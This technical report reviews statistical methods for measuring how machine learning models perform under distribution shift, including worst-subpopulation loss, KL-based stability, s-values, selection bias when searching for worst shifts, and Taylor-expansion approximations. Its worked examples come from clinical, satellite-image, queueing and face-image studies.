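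When the failure rate exceeds α, the worst-subpopulation loss is 1. In the running example, the model is wrong on 10.3% of patients, so there is a subpopulation of 5% on which it is wrong every time. As with a KL ball, the loss depends only on the error rate, not on which patients the model gets wrong. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the loss can rise by 20 percentage points at α = 5%.

The worst-case loss is more informative when it covers only subpopulations that someone could describe in advance. The evaluator chooses attributes Z, such as age, and allows only the distribution of Z to change. Let μ(Z) be the average loss among examples with attributes Z. The worst-subpopulation loss is then the tail average of μ(Z) instead of ℓ. The table compares the two for the running example, using whether a patient is over ninety as the only attribute.

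| Smallest share α | Any patients | Defined by age group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 52% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 13% |
| 5% | 100% | 16% |
| 2% | 100% | 25% |
| 1% | 100% | 40% |

In the row for 2%, where the weights are capped at 50, the worst case is the shift used throughout this report, so no other shift in age group with the same cap gives a higher loss.

The choice of attributes matters as much as the choice of α. A short list of fixed groups can miss combinations of attributes. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li and colleagues show that the error of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. They therefore let Z include any number of attributes, continuous or discrete, and suggest choosing α from the size of a group that matters. In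 the warfarin data, for example, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up about 5%.

Leaving out a relevant attribute makes the estimated worst-case loss too low. Kallus proves the corresponding result for the effects of a policy on individuals. If recorded characteristics define the worst-affected tenth of people, the average effect on that tenth may understate the harm to the worst-affected tenth overall, but it cannot overstate it. The average effect for each set of characteristics is not enough to determine the size of the gap. Likewise, each figure in the table's age-group column is a lower limit on the corresponding figure in the "any patients" column.

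### Estimating a loss that nobody observes

With two age groups, the evaluator can average the losses in each. With many attributes, each test example may have a unique combination, and its single observed loss says little about μ(Z). Li and colleagues estimate the worst-subpopulation loss in two stages and then correct the result:

1. Divide the test set into several parts. Set one part aside and use the others to train a regression model that predicts an example's loss from its attributes.
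2. On the part set aside, average the highest α of the predicted losses.
3. Take the examples in that tail and add the average of their actual losses minus their predicted losses.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

The correction matters because selecting the examples with the highest predicted losses tends to select those whose losses the regression overestimates. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time regardless of the attributes, but the regression's predictions vary around 10% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the predictions are normally distributed, the highest 5% of them average about 20%. The actual losses of those examples still average 10%, so the correction subtracts the extra ten points. If the regression instead smooths its predictions too much, it underestimates the highest losses, and the correction raises the estimate.

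After the correction, the estimate is essentially the average observed loss of the examples that the regression ranked worst. The remaining error comes from ranking the wrong examples worst. It makes the model look safer than it is, because no group of share α has a higher average loss than the worst group, but it is usually small. If the regression's errors are of size ε, it misplaces only examples within about ε of the cut-off, which make up a share of the examples roughly proportional to ε. Each swap changes the loss by about ε, so the total error is proportional to ε².

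This leads to the paper's main guarantee. If the regression's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), the remaining bias shrinks faster than n^(−2/3), and the ordinary sampling error of order n^(−1/2) dominates. The estimate is then approximately normal, and the usual confidence intervals are valid in large samples. For losses between 0 and 1, its standard error also satisfies the 1/√(αn) bound, so estimating μ(Z) does not change the bound. The guarantee assumes that few examples have predicted losses exactly at the cut-off, an assumption that fails when there are only a few distinct groups.

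### Smaller subpopulations

Li and colleagues also prove error bounds for finite test sets, and these grow faster than the standard error as α shrinks. One bound includes a term that is proportional to 1/α and, for simple regression models, shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2). When α is halved, keeping this term the same takes about four times as many examples, while keeping the standard error the same takes twice as many. The bound also includes 2/α times the error of the best regression model in the class, which more data cannot reduce.

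For large neural networks, that bound is too loose to use. An alternative bound depends on how well the regression predicts new losses rather than on the network's complexity, but part of it shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Halving α could then take sixteen times as many examples. These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they don't show that an estimate needs that much data.

An evaluator can fix the highest acceptable loss instead of α and find the smallest share at which the worst-subpopulation loss stays below it. Li and colleagues call this share a certificate of robustness. In the running example, with an acceptable error rate of 20%, the certificate is 3% if subpopulations are defined by age group. One third of the worst 3% of patients are then over ninety, and the rest are younger. If any patients can form a subpopulation, the certificate is 52%, so the model can fail the standard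 on a majority of patients.

The estimated certificate has a relative error bound. If the true certificate is at or above a floor chosen in advance, the estimate is off by at most a stated proportion. That proportion is small when losses in the tail are well above the cut-off. In the running example, predicting every loss two points too low would reduce the estimated certificate from 3% to 2.5%. The bound becomes very large as the floor approaches zero, and Li and colleagues conjecture that no method can avoid this.

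### The CLIP experiment

A worst-subpopulation loss would be useful if it identified models that perform better on later data. Li and colleagues tested this on satellite images, which models had to sort into 62 categories of land use. They compared three conventional image models with a version of CLIP pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. They computed the worst-subpopulation losses on images from 2002–2013 and then tested the models on images from 2016–2018. They defined the subpopulations by attributes that included location, year and cloud cover, and in some analyses the correct category.

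The loss was cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct category.

| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Later accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet, standard training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet, training for stability | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
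| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

Selecting a model by average loss on the earlier images would have favoured the DenseNet trained for stability, which had the lowest accuracy on the later images. CLIP had a much lower worst-subpopulation loss than the other three models, and the gap widened as α shrank. It was also the most accurate model on the later images.

The comparison of losses is less fair than it looks. Li and colleagues rescaled CLIP's confidence until its average loss, originally 1.6, matched that of the worst other model, so that CLIP would have no advantage on average. But if the rescaling made CLIP less confident, it would also have removed the very large losses that come from confident mistakes.

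Their additional comparisons show how much a model's confidence can affect this loss. At α = 10%, two other versions of CLIP had worst-subpopulation losses of 3.47 and 3.54, while two conventional models with similar accuracy had losses of 5.05 and 6.07. A model that gave all 62 categories equal probability would have a loss of ln 62, or 4.13, on every image, so it would beat both conventional models on this measure without using any information from the images.

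The later accuracies are better evidence, because rescaling confidence does not change which category a model ranks first. In the additional comparisons, CLIP was again more accurate on the later images, with 45% against 40% in one and 48% against 45% in the other. But all of these results favour CLIP over conventional models, so they don't show that the measure can rank models of the same kind. Li and colleagues also found that their regression underestimated a DenseNet's most extreme losses. They argue that this made their comparison conservative, because the underestimation was worse for the conventional models, but it also means the estimate can miss the tail it is meant to measure.

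Li and colleagues also tested models on warfarin data from 4,788 patients, with less emphasis on ranking the models. They defined subpopulations using every recorded feature. A linear model did about as well as more complicated ones even at α = 5%, which supports using the simpler model. But every model did badly at that size, with losses up to six times the average.

### Changing one part of the distribution

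Even when the attributes are restricted, all the remaining ones can change together. If age and test ordering are both attributes, the worst subpopulation may have an unusual age distribution, even when the evaluator only wants to know about a new testing policy. Subbaswamy and colleagues solve this by dividing the attributes into those that may change and those whose distribution must stay fixed. In the sepsis study, test ordering could change while the distribution of demographics and disease status stayed fixed.

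The method then selects the same share α of patients within every group defined by the fixed attributes. Among 80-year-old women with sepsis, for example, it might select mostly those without a test, but it must select a share α of them. The worst-case loss is the tail average within each group, averaged over all the groups. Each group has its own cut-off, so the estimate requires a second regression to predict the cut-off from the fixed attributes. (Subbaswamy and colleagues use α for the share left out, so their 1 − α is the α used here.)

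When the attributes that may change take only a few values, many predicted losses are equal and the cut-off is ambiguous. Subbaswamy and colleagues add a tiny random amount to each prediction to break the ties. This changes the worst-case loss by at most the largest amount added, which was 0.00001 in their experiment.

They warn that small subpopulations may require a large test set, because the variance formula contains a factor of 1/α². For losses between 0 and 1, that factor overstates the problem, because only about a share α of the examples contribute to the tail and the variance grows roughly as 1/α. Their more serious warning is that regression models that smooth their predictions can miss rare groups with high losses, which makes the estimated worst case too low. The correction step cannot add the missed groups, because it only adjusts the predicted losses of the patients the regression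 selected.

The experiment used 10,000 held-out emergency patients from the first hospital. At α = 39%, the worst subpopulation had a test-ordering rate of 23%, the same as at the second hospital. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimated worst case and well inside its 95% confidence interval. A second model, trained to be stable when ordering habits change, did significantly better than the conventional one at α of 10% or less. The conventional model also outperformed qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on every subpopulation tested.

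The agreement between the hospitals is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and choosing α = 39% required knowing the second hospital's ordering rate. Sepsis was also slightly more common there (2.8% instead of 2.1%), which could explain some of the lost accuracy. Accuracy is a weak measure for such a rare condition. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9% of patients at the first hospital, and it would appear perfectly stable at every α because the method holds disease status fixed.

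The worst change in policy can also be unrealistic. When Thams and colleagues apply the method to their simulated clinic, the clinic always tests more healthy patients and fewer sick ones in the worst case. At α = 50%, it tests 54% of healthy patients instead of 27%, and 46% of sick patients instead of 73%. At 27% or below, α no longer limits the shift, and the clinic tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues prefer to limit the shift with a few parameters that describe how testing can change.

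### A dispute over the correction

Li and colleagues claim that the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues is not truly debiased, because errors in its regressions still have a first-order effect on the result. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the cut-off from separate data, which Li and colleagues argue requires its own correction. Li and colleagues instead choose the cut-off that minimises the formula on the data at hand. They also say that the published proof is wrong, partly because it uses a theorem about minimisation to differentiate a formula that contains no minimum. Subbaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

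The objection to the proof may be right, but the estimator itself seems sound. With no fixed attributes, it simplifies to

estimate = η̂ + (1/α) × average of [ℓ − η̂ if the predicted loss is at least η̂, otherwise 0]

where η̂ is the estimated cut-off. Suppose η̂ is too high by a small amount d. The first term is then too high by d. In the second term, the excess loss of each selected example is too low by d, and since a share α of examples is selected, multiplying by 1/α makes that term too low by d as well. The two errors cancel. A wrong cut-off also changes which examples are selected, but only near the cut-off, where the average excess loss is close to zero. Errors in the predicted losses have the same small effect. What remains is of second order, as in the method of Li and colleagues, provided that losses are not bunched at the cut-off. The same argument works within each group when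 some attributes are fixed.

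## Estimating the smallest shift that does unacceptable harm

To compute a worst-case loss, someone has to choose a radius ρ or a smallest share α, and few people have a view on how many nats the future will differ from the past. Most can say what loss would be unacceptable. Stability requires only that loss, y:

stability = minimum of KL(Q‖P) over all targets Q with E_Q[ℓ] ≥ y

Namkoong and colleagues argue that analysts can set y from past data and knowledge of their field. They compare the method to the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which was credible because a hidden cause would have had to be implausibly strong to explain the association away. Similarly, a model looks safe if only an implausible shift would make its loss unacceptable. Someone still has to decide whether a shift of, say, 0.3 nats is implausible, so the difficulty of choosing a radius returns when interpreting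 the result. This difficulty matters less when the aim is only to rank models.

### The dual formula and the plug-in estimate

The identity behind the KL worst case also gives a formula for stability. For any λ ≥ 0 and any target whose expected loss is at least y,

KL(Q‖P) ≥ λ × E_Q[ℓ] − ln E_P[exp(λℓ)] ≥ λy − ln E_P[exp(λℓ)]

Both inequalities become equalities when Q is the exponentially tilted distribution, with weights proportional to exp(λℓ), and λ is just large enough to raise its average loss to y. Therefore

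stability = maximum over λ ≥ 0 of λy − ln E_P[exp(λℓ)]

Stability is the smallest KL radius at which the worst-case expected loss reaches a chosen threshold y, so it is the inverse function of the worst-case loss over a KL ball. A failure rate of 1% can rise to 36% within a radius of 1 nat, so the model's stability at a threshold of 36% is 1 nat. For a normally distributed loss with mean μ and standard deviation s, stability is (y − μ)²/(2s²), and the nearest harmful distribution is the same normal distribution with its mean moved to y.

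The plug-in estimate replaces E_P[exp(λℓ)] with the average of exp(λℓ) over the test set. The best λ can be found with a one-dimensional search, because the average loss of the tilted test set rises with λ. The estimate is too high on average, which again makes the model look safer than it is. It is infinite if no loss in the test set reaches y, and otherwise it is at most ln n, the size of the shift that puts all the weight on one example. With 1,000 examples, a finite estimate therefore cannot exceed 6.9 nats.

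For pass/fail losses, a confidence interval for the failure rate converts directly into one for stability. With a threshold of 20%, a model that fails 10 of 1,000 tests has an estimated stability of 0.43 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.57. If the model passes all 1,000, the estimate is infinite, but the data support only a lower limit of 0.66 nats.

### Why the error can shrink so slowly

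A small error in λ hardly affects the estimate, because the formula is at its maximum there. What remains is the error in the average of exp(λℓ). Dividing by the true average turns exp(λℓ) into the weight w of the nearest harmful distribution, so

estimated stability − stability ≈ 1 − (1/n) × Σ w(zᵢ)

The variance of the estimate is therefore about the chi-square divergence (the variance of the weights) divided by n. Stability is a KL divergence, but the precision of its estimate depends on the chi-square divergence, which can be infinite.

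That happens easily when large losses become rare only exponentially. Suppose the probability that a loss ℓ exceeds t shrinks like exp(−σt), where σ is now the tail rate, not a standard deviation. Then exp(λℓ) exceeds a large value u with probability about u^(−σ/λ). The second moment of exp(λℓ) is finite only if λ is below σ/2. Above that, the largest term dominates the error. The largest of n losses is about ln n/σ, so the largest exp(λℓ) is about n^(λ/σ), and it contributes about n^(λ/σ − 1) to the average.

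A higher threshold requires a larger λ. For a gamma distribution with shape k, the best λ is σ − k/y. With this λ, the error is of order n^(−k/(σy)), which shrinks more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2) once σy exceeds 2k.

Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this slowdown. They consider nonnegative losses with gamma-like tails and a common tail rate σ, for which the best λ is at most σ − k/y, with k between ½ and 1. Over this class, the smallest achievable error, apart from logarithmic factors, is of order

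n^(−min(1/2, k/(σy)))

and the plug-in estimate achieves it. The table applies the result to exponential losses with σ = 1, which have an average of 1, taking k close to 1.

| Threshold y | Stability | Source examples with losses above y | Error shrinks roughly as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 nats | 14% | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 4 | 1.61 nats | 1.8% | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
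| 10 | 6.70 nats | 0.0045% | n^(−1/10) | 1,000 times |

The stabilities come from the formula σy − 1 − ln(σy). At y = 10, the plain plug-in estimate is infinite for about 96% of test sets with 1,000 examples, because they contain no loss above 10. The proof uses λ only up to σ − k/y, so strictly it covers an estimate with the same limit, which is always finite. With that limit, the estimate is about 7.2 nats for a typical test set of 1,000 examples and about 6.9 nats for a typical test set of a million.

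Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold is only about 810 samples here (the exponential of 6.70), but it is a poor guide because the log-weights do not cluster around their mean. Their standard deviation is nine nats under the nearest harmful distribution.

If the tail is lighter than exponential, as it is for normal or bounded losses, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2) at any fixed threshold. The slowdown therefore affects quantities such as costs, waiting times and cross-entropy, not error rates. Even for light tails, the guarantee holds only up to a maximum λ. For pass/fail losses, that limit excludes models that fail extremely rarely, the same models for which the KL worst case was hard to estimate.

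### Two sources that the data cannot separate

The lower bound uses Le Cam's method again. Namkoong and colleagues construct two sources with the same density up to a loss of about ln n/σ, roughly the largest loss that n examples usually include. Above that loss, both sources have the same total probability, of order 1/n at most, but the most extreme losses are rarer in one of them. A test set of n examples contains too few losses that large to show which source it came from.

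The region still affects stability because exp(λℓ) is very large there. It contributes about exp(−(σ − λ) × ln n/σ) to the average of exp(λℓ). With λ = σ − k/y, this is n^(−k/(σy)). The two stabilities differ by about this amount, apart from logarithmic factors, which gives the lower bound.

The theorem applies only to very large test sets. With σ = 1, y = 4 and k = 0.9, its conditions require more than 10²² examples. For test sets of realistic size, simulations of the plug-in estimate are better evidence. In simulations with exponential losses and up to 40,000 examples, the estimate's error fell more slowly with added examples as σy rose from 1.8 to 2.2.

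This assumes that every source in the class has the same tail rate. If the class also includes a source whose tail rate is 1 − 1/ln n times as large, no estimator can have an expected error smaller than order 1/ln n. The tail rate determines where the average of exp(λℓ) becomes infinite, and n examples reach only about ln n/σ into the tail. Halving an error of 1/ln n requires squaring the number of examples, such as from 1,000 to a million.

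### Scheduling jobs in a queue

Namkoong and colleagues used stability to compare three policies for scheduling three types of job on a single server. The cost of each job grew with the square of the time it spent in the system. The first policy served jobs in order of arrival. The second, the generalised c-μ rule, multiplied the rate at which a job's cost was rising by the speed at which the server could process it, and served the job with the highest product. The third was a neural network trained on the simulator by reinforcement learning.

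They simulated 100,000 runs for each policy and set the threshold at 3,720.66, about twice the neural network's average cost.

| Policy | Average cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised c-μ rule | 1,929 | 0.212 |
| Neural network | 1,862 | 0.157 |
| Order of arrival | 2,346 | 0.039 |

The neural network had the lowest average cost, but a smaller shift was enough to double it. For scale, moving one normally distributed feature by 0.65 standard deviations gives a divergence of 0.212 nats, and moving it by 0.56 gives 0.157.

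In simulations of five specific shifts, such as a sudden rise in arrivals or a gradual slowdown in service, the c-μ rule was more robust than the network, consistent with its stability. Namkoong and colleagues caution that stability may be of little use for predicting performance when the real shift does not resemble the worst case.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the values. In the first version of the paper, with the same threshold and nearly the same average costs, Namkoong and colleagues reported stabilities of 0.236, 0.225 and 0.108. The order is the same as in the later version, but 0.108 is almost three times the corresponding later value, perhaps because the simulation changed.

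They also favour stability because its ranking held for every threshold from 3,000 to 4,000, while the ranking by worst-case loss over a KL ball changed with the radius. This difference comes from the range of thresholds they chose. The two measures are inverses, so a ranking that changes with the radius must also change with the threshold. At a threshold of 1,900, the c-μ rule has a stability of zero because its average cost already exceeds 1,900, while the network's stability is positive.

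### Predicting visits to the doctor

The other experiment used the National Health Interview Survey of American households. Namkoong and colleagues trained three models on 2015 data to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. They allowed only ten attributes to shift, including education, working hours and the number of home visits by health professionals. They used a regression to estimate each model's error rate given those attributes, then calculated the stability of the predicted error rates at a threshold of 44%, about three times the original error.

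| Model | Error rate, 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

LightGBM had the lowest error rate and the lowest stability. Its accuracy fell substantially on data from 2016 to 2018, while that of the other two models did not. It had relied too heavily on home visits, whose distribution changed a great deal. The 2015 error rates alone gave no reason to expect this drop.

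But the sizes of the gaps in stability did not match the differences in later performance. The random forest was only 0.07 nats more stable than LightGBM but did much better in later years. Logistic regression was 0.26 nats more stable than the random forest, but the two performed similarly in those years. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. In the revised paper, they use a longer list of attributes for the main comparison, and LightGBM is clearly less stable than both other models. But they had already published the results for later years, so the new comparison's agreement with those results is not an independent test. They leave open how to choose the attributes.

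The regression adds an error that the convergence results do not cover, because they assume the evaluator observes the losses directly. As with subpopulations, too much smoothing makes the model look safer than it is, and this calculation has no correction step.

### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask how small a shift could reverse the sign of a statistical estimate, such as a regression coefficient or the average effect of a treatment. They take the smallest KL divergence that brings the estimate to zero and define

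s-value = exp(−smallest KL divergence)

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough to do unacceptable harm, and an s-value of 0 means that no shift within the source's coverage can. If the estimate is the average of ℓ − y, the s-value is exp(−stability), so the three stabilities for exponential losses become s-values of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.001. Any subpopulation whose average loss reaches y can make up at most a share s of the source, where s is the s-value.

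They also define directional s-values, which allow only the distribution of chosen variables to change. In the running example, with a threshold of 20%, the s-value is 0.96 if any patients can become more common and 0.40 if only the share of over-nineties can change. An evaluator can compare directional s-values across variables to decide which variables to measure in a new setting.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler intend the s-value mainly for ranking, but suggest from experience that a value above 0.6 indicates instability. That corresponds to a stability below 0.51 nats. By this rule, all three queueing policies are unstable and all three health models pass, including the one that failed in later years. They also say that a threshold should depend on the expected shift.

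Their example of Anscombe's quartet shows another limit of the s-value, which measures sensitivity to shifts but not sampling error. These four small data sets have nearly the same regression slope and the same p-value, but look very different when plotted. The s-values of the slope are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. In the second data set the points follow a curve, and giving more weight to the points near its peak flattens the line. In the fourth, ten of the eleven points have the same horizontal position, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. No reweighting of those points gives a slope of zero, so the s-value is 0, the best possible score, even though the result rests on one observation.

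Gupta and Rothenhäusler prove that the plug-in estimate converges for averages but give no rate. The rates for stability supply one, because a small absolute error in stability produces an equal relative error in the s-value.

### Other distances and other losses

Namkoong and colleagues also derive dual formulas for other divergences. They conjecture that the choice of divergence matters less for stability than for worst-case training, because stability depends only on the distribution of the loss, a single number. The choice does affect how much data an evaluator needs. For exponential losses with σ = 1 and y of at least 2, the smallest harmful chi-square divergence is 2 × exp(y − 2) − 1, which is about 14 at y = 4 and 6,000 at y = 10. Its plug-in estimate averages squared excess losses instead of exponentials, so the error shrinks as n^(−1/2) at every threshold. A standard error of 10%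 still takes about 4,300 examples at y = 4 and 1.8 million at y = 10.

A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, so it allows for losses that the source never produces. It can be uninformative when applied to the loss alone. If the loss can take any value and shifts are measured by squared distance, the smallest shift that raises the average loss from μ to y adds the same amount to every loss. The size of that shift is (y − μ)², which ranks models by their average loss regardless of the tail.

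*Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis* cites evidence that algorithms designed to withstand shifts have performed notably worse on real data, so it evaluates the stability of existing models instead of training robust ones.

All these forms of stability concern the average loss, but someone who will run a model a million times may care more about the single worst outcome, which a small KL divergence does little to limit. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small KL or Wasserstein shift can raise the one-in-N loss, the level that a loss exceeds with probability 1/N, by any chosen amount once N is large enough. The proof starts with exponentially distributed losses and shifts a fraction 2/N of them up by ln N + D. If N is a million and D is 10, the one-in-a-million loss rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8, while the average loss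 rises by only 0.00005 and the KL divergence is at most 0.00003 nats.

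## Searching for the worst shift with noisy estimates

Evaluators often don't know which shift to worry about, so they use one test set to estimate the loss under many possible shifts and report the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average.

The proof is short. Suppose there are K shifts, and shift m is truly the worst, with loss L_m. The highest of the K estimates is never below the estimate for shift m, and that estimate averages L_m. Therefore

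average of the highest estimate ≥ L_m

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) proves that the same kind of bias occurs for decisions that look best on the data used to choose them. It calls this bias the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler.

The size of the bias depends mostly on how noisy the estimates are. If all the shifts have the same true loss and independent normal errors with standard deviation s, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5s on average for 10 shifts, 2.5s for 100 and 3.2s for 1,000. The search also tends to pick shifts with noisier estimates, and larger shifts have noisier estimates. Suppose one shift has a true loss of 10% and its estimate has a standard deviation of ten points, while another has a true loss of 15% and a standard deviation of one point. The first will look worse about 31% of the time.

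For example, suppose 20 rare diagnoses each make up 1% of the source, and each of 20 targets raises a different one to 50%. The model is wrong on 10% of patients whatever their diagnosis, so its true error rate is 10% on every target. A test set of 1,000 patients has on average ten patients and one mistake per rare diagnosis. The rare diagnosis with the most mistakes has 3.2 on average, and each of them adds about five percentage points to the estimate for the target that raises that diagnosis. The highest of the 20 estimates averages 21%, about twice the true worst-case error rate.

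A search can also exploit gaps in the data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) describes this for decision rules chosen by their weighted average reward. If all rewards are negative, a rule that picks only actions missing from the data gets an estimate of zero, which is higher than any rule can truly achieve. This can happen with the plain estimate because its weights need not add up to n.

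The proof above assumes a fixed list of targets, so it does not cover the plug-in estimate for a KL ball, whose targets change with the test set. That estimate is too low on average.

### What a separate sample fixes

An evaluator can choose the shift on one sample and estimate its loss on another, so that the noise that influenced the choice does not affect the estimate. In the example with 20 diagnoses, the second estimate averages 10%, which is correct. If the second sample also has 1,000 patients, the estimate still has a standard deviation of five percentage points, because new data do not make the weights smaller.

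A new sample does not improve the search either. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of patients with one of the diagnoses, so the true worst case is 25%. With 1,000 patients, the search picks that diagnosis only about 60% of the time. Otherwise it picks a harmless one, and the second sample gives a reassuring estimate of about 10%. The second estimate therefore averages about 19%. In general, its average is a lower limit on the worst-case loss. An upper limit requires confidence limits that hold for all the shifts at once. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the similar point that correcting the evaluation of a decision rule does not help anyone find a better one.

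Splitting the data in several ways uses more of it but changes what the estimate describes. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares such schemes for the problem of choosing whom to treat on a fixed budget. Repeating the choice on each split and scoring it on held-out data evaluates the selection procedure rather than any single choice. For a search over shifts, the result would be an average over several shifts. Using separate data only for the auxiliary regression models does not remove the bias, because the search has already selected cases that noise made look good.

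A second sample also can't correct wrong weights or a wrong model of the outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that evaluation based on a predictive model stays biased even with four separate samples, two to train the models and two to choose and evaluate the decision rule.

### Shifts described by a few parameters

Thams and colleagues limit the search to changes that someone can describe. The evaluator picks the parts of the distribution that may change, such as how doctors order tests, and keeps the rest fixed. A parameter δ sets the size and direction of each change.

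Let W be a variable whose distribution may change and Z the variables it depends on. In the clinic example, W is whether a doctor orders a test and Z is disease status. The method requires the distribution of W given Z to have the form

P(W | Z) = g(W) × exp(η(Z) × T(W) − h(η(Z)))

Any yes-or-no variable fits this form: T(W) is W, η is the log-odds of a yes, and h makes the probabilities add up to 1. A continuous variable fits only if its distribution belongs to a suitable family, such as the normal or gamma distributions.

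A shift adds s(Z; δ) to η(Z). The other factors cancel, so the weight is

w = exp(s × T(W) + h(η) − h(η + s))

If several variables shift, the overall weight is the product of their individual weights. In the clinic, the new testing policy corresponds to adding 1 to the log-odds for healthy patients. No value of δ creates a coverage problem, because the weights are always positive and finite.

The parameters also make it easier to exclude unrealistic shifts. Thams and colleagues show how this might work for a model that is 75% accurate in the simulated clinic. With no limits on δ, the worst case is again a clinic that tests only the healthy, and accuracy falls to 16%. Limiting how differently testing can change for the two groups raises the worst-case accuracy to 50%, but the worst case is then a clinic that tests nobody. If testing changes by the same log-odds for everyone and the overall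 rate falls by at most 20 percentage points, the worst-case accuracy is 69%. Someone who knows the clinic must judge whether the shift found in each round is plausible, and the final figure depends on that judgement.

These limits can also affect which model is better. A model that predicts disease from age alone has the same loss under any testing policy. In another simulation, a model that also used test orders and results did better than the age-only model over a wide range of testing rates, and worse only when testing fell by a large amount. Choosing the age-only model for its stability would make sense only if such a fall were realistic.

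### Replacing the weights with a quadratic

Finding the worst δ by reweighting is difficult because the estimated loss can have many local peaks. Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near δ = 0 with a second-order Taylor expansion:

loss at δ ≈ source loss + δᵀG + ½ × δᵀHδ

The gradient G measures how fast the loss changes as the shift begins, and the Hessian H measures how that rate itself changes. Both depend only on the source distribution. To see why, take one variable with s = δ, and let ε be T(W) minus its average given Z. Expanding the weight gives

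w ≈ 1 + δε + ½ × δ² × (ε² − variance of T(W) given Z)

Multiplying by the loss and averaging over the source gives

G = average of cov(ℓ, T(W) | Z)

H = average of cov(ℓ, ε² | Z)

If the loss tends to be higher for tested patients than for untested patients with the same disease status, G is positive and more testing initially raises the loss.

The evaluator estimates these covariances with two regressions, one predicting the loss and the other T(W), both from Z. The average product of the two regressions' residuals estimates G. The average product of the loss residual and the squared residual of T(W) estimates H. When two variables shift together, H also includes the covariance between the loss and the product of the two variables' residuals.

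Maximising a quadratic over all δ up to a given length is a standard problem with fast algorithms, even when the quadratic has no single peak.

The expansion's error depends on how much the second derivative changes during the shift. For one variable with s = δ, the bound is

error ≤ ½ × |δ|² × largest change in H between the source and the target

The source data do not directly show how large this change is, because it depends on losses under the shifted distributions. The change is zero, and the expansion is exact, for mean shifts of any size if the data come from a linear model with normal variables and the loss is squared error. The same is true if a model's predictions are off by the same amount everywhere. Thams and colleagues derive a simpler bound proportional to δ⁴, but they assume that the squared prediction errors at any two points differ by at most a constant times the squared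 distance between the points. Only a constant error satisfies that condition everywhere, and the expansion is already exact in that case, so the simpler bound adds nothing.

### How much variance the expansion saves

Consider a standard normal variable X whose mean shifts to δ, and let the loss be X itself, so that the true target loss is δ. As with any such shift, the squared weight contributes a factor of exp(δ²) and moves the average to a normal distribution centred at 2δ:

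E_P[w² × X²] = exp(δ²) × (1 + 4δ²)

variance of the weighted estimate = [exp(δ²) × (1 + 4δ²) − δ²]/n

For large δ, this grows in proportion to δ² × exp(δ²). The expansion instead averages

X × [1 + δX + ½ × δ² × (X² − 1)]

The highest power of δ here is δ², so the variance grows no faster than δ⁴. It works out to (1 + 4δ² + 2.5δ⁴)/n. (Thams and colleagues leave out the −1 in this example and get 1 + 5δ² + 3.75δ⁴, which grows at the same rate.)

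| Shift δ, which is also the true loss | Standard deviation with 1,000 examples, weighting | Standard deviation with 1,000 examples, expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 0.49 |

This example favours the expansion because the true loss is a straight line in δ, so the expansion has no bias.

Thams and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated clinic, repeating each estimate 1,000 times. When the log-odds of ordering a test shifted, the weighted estimate stayed close to the true loss even for large shifts, while the estimate from the expansion became less accurate. Age was normally distributed, and when its mean shifted, the variance of the weighted estimate rose sharply.

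They conclude that weighting tends to work well for binary variables, but this also depends on neither value being rare. A weight cannot exceed one divided by the original probability of the value it applies to. For a healthy patient of average age who was tested, that limit is about 3.7. Being over ninety is also a binary variable, but it is rare enough in the running example to give a weight of 50.

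They also tested shifts in three normally distributed variables. When the data were linear, weighting and the expansion both had a median error near zero, but the weighting estimates varied more. Both methods' estimates were too low when the data were nonlinear. Capping the weights at their 99th percentile reduced the variance but gave estimates further from the truth than the expansion's.

### The face-image experiment

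In their main experiment, Thams and colleagues searched for shifts that would reduce the accuracy of a classifier that predicted gender from images of faces. An image generator produced the faces from attributes such as age, baldness and glasses. The shifts changed the distributions of eight attributes through 31 parameters. Because the faces were synthetic, the researchers could generate new images under any shift and measure the classifier's true accuracy.

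The classifier's original accuracy was 0.912. They drew 100 validation sets of 1,000 images and searched each one with both methods, limiting the length of δ to 2. On average, weighting estimated an accuracy of 0.821 under the shift it found, but the true accuracy was 0.889. The expansion estimated 0.863 under the shift it found, and the true accuracy was 0.874. The expansion found the more harmful shift in 96% of the validation sets and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for weighting.

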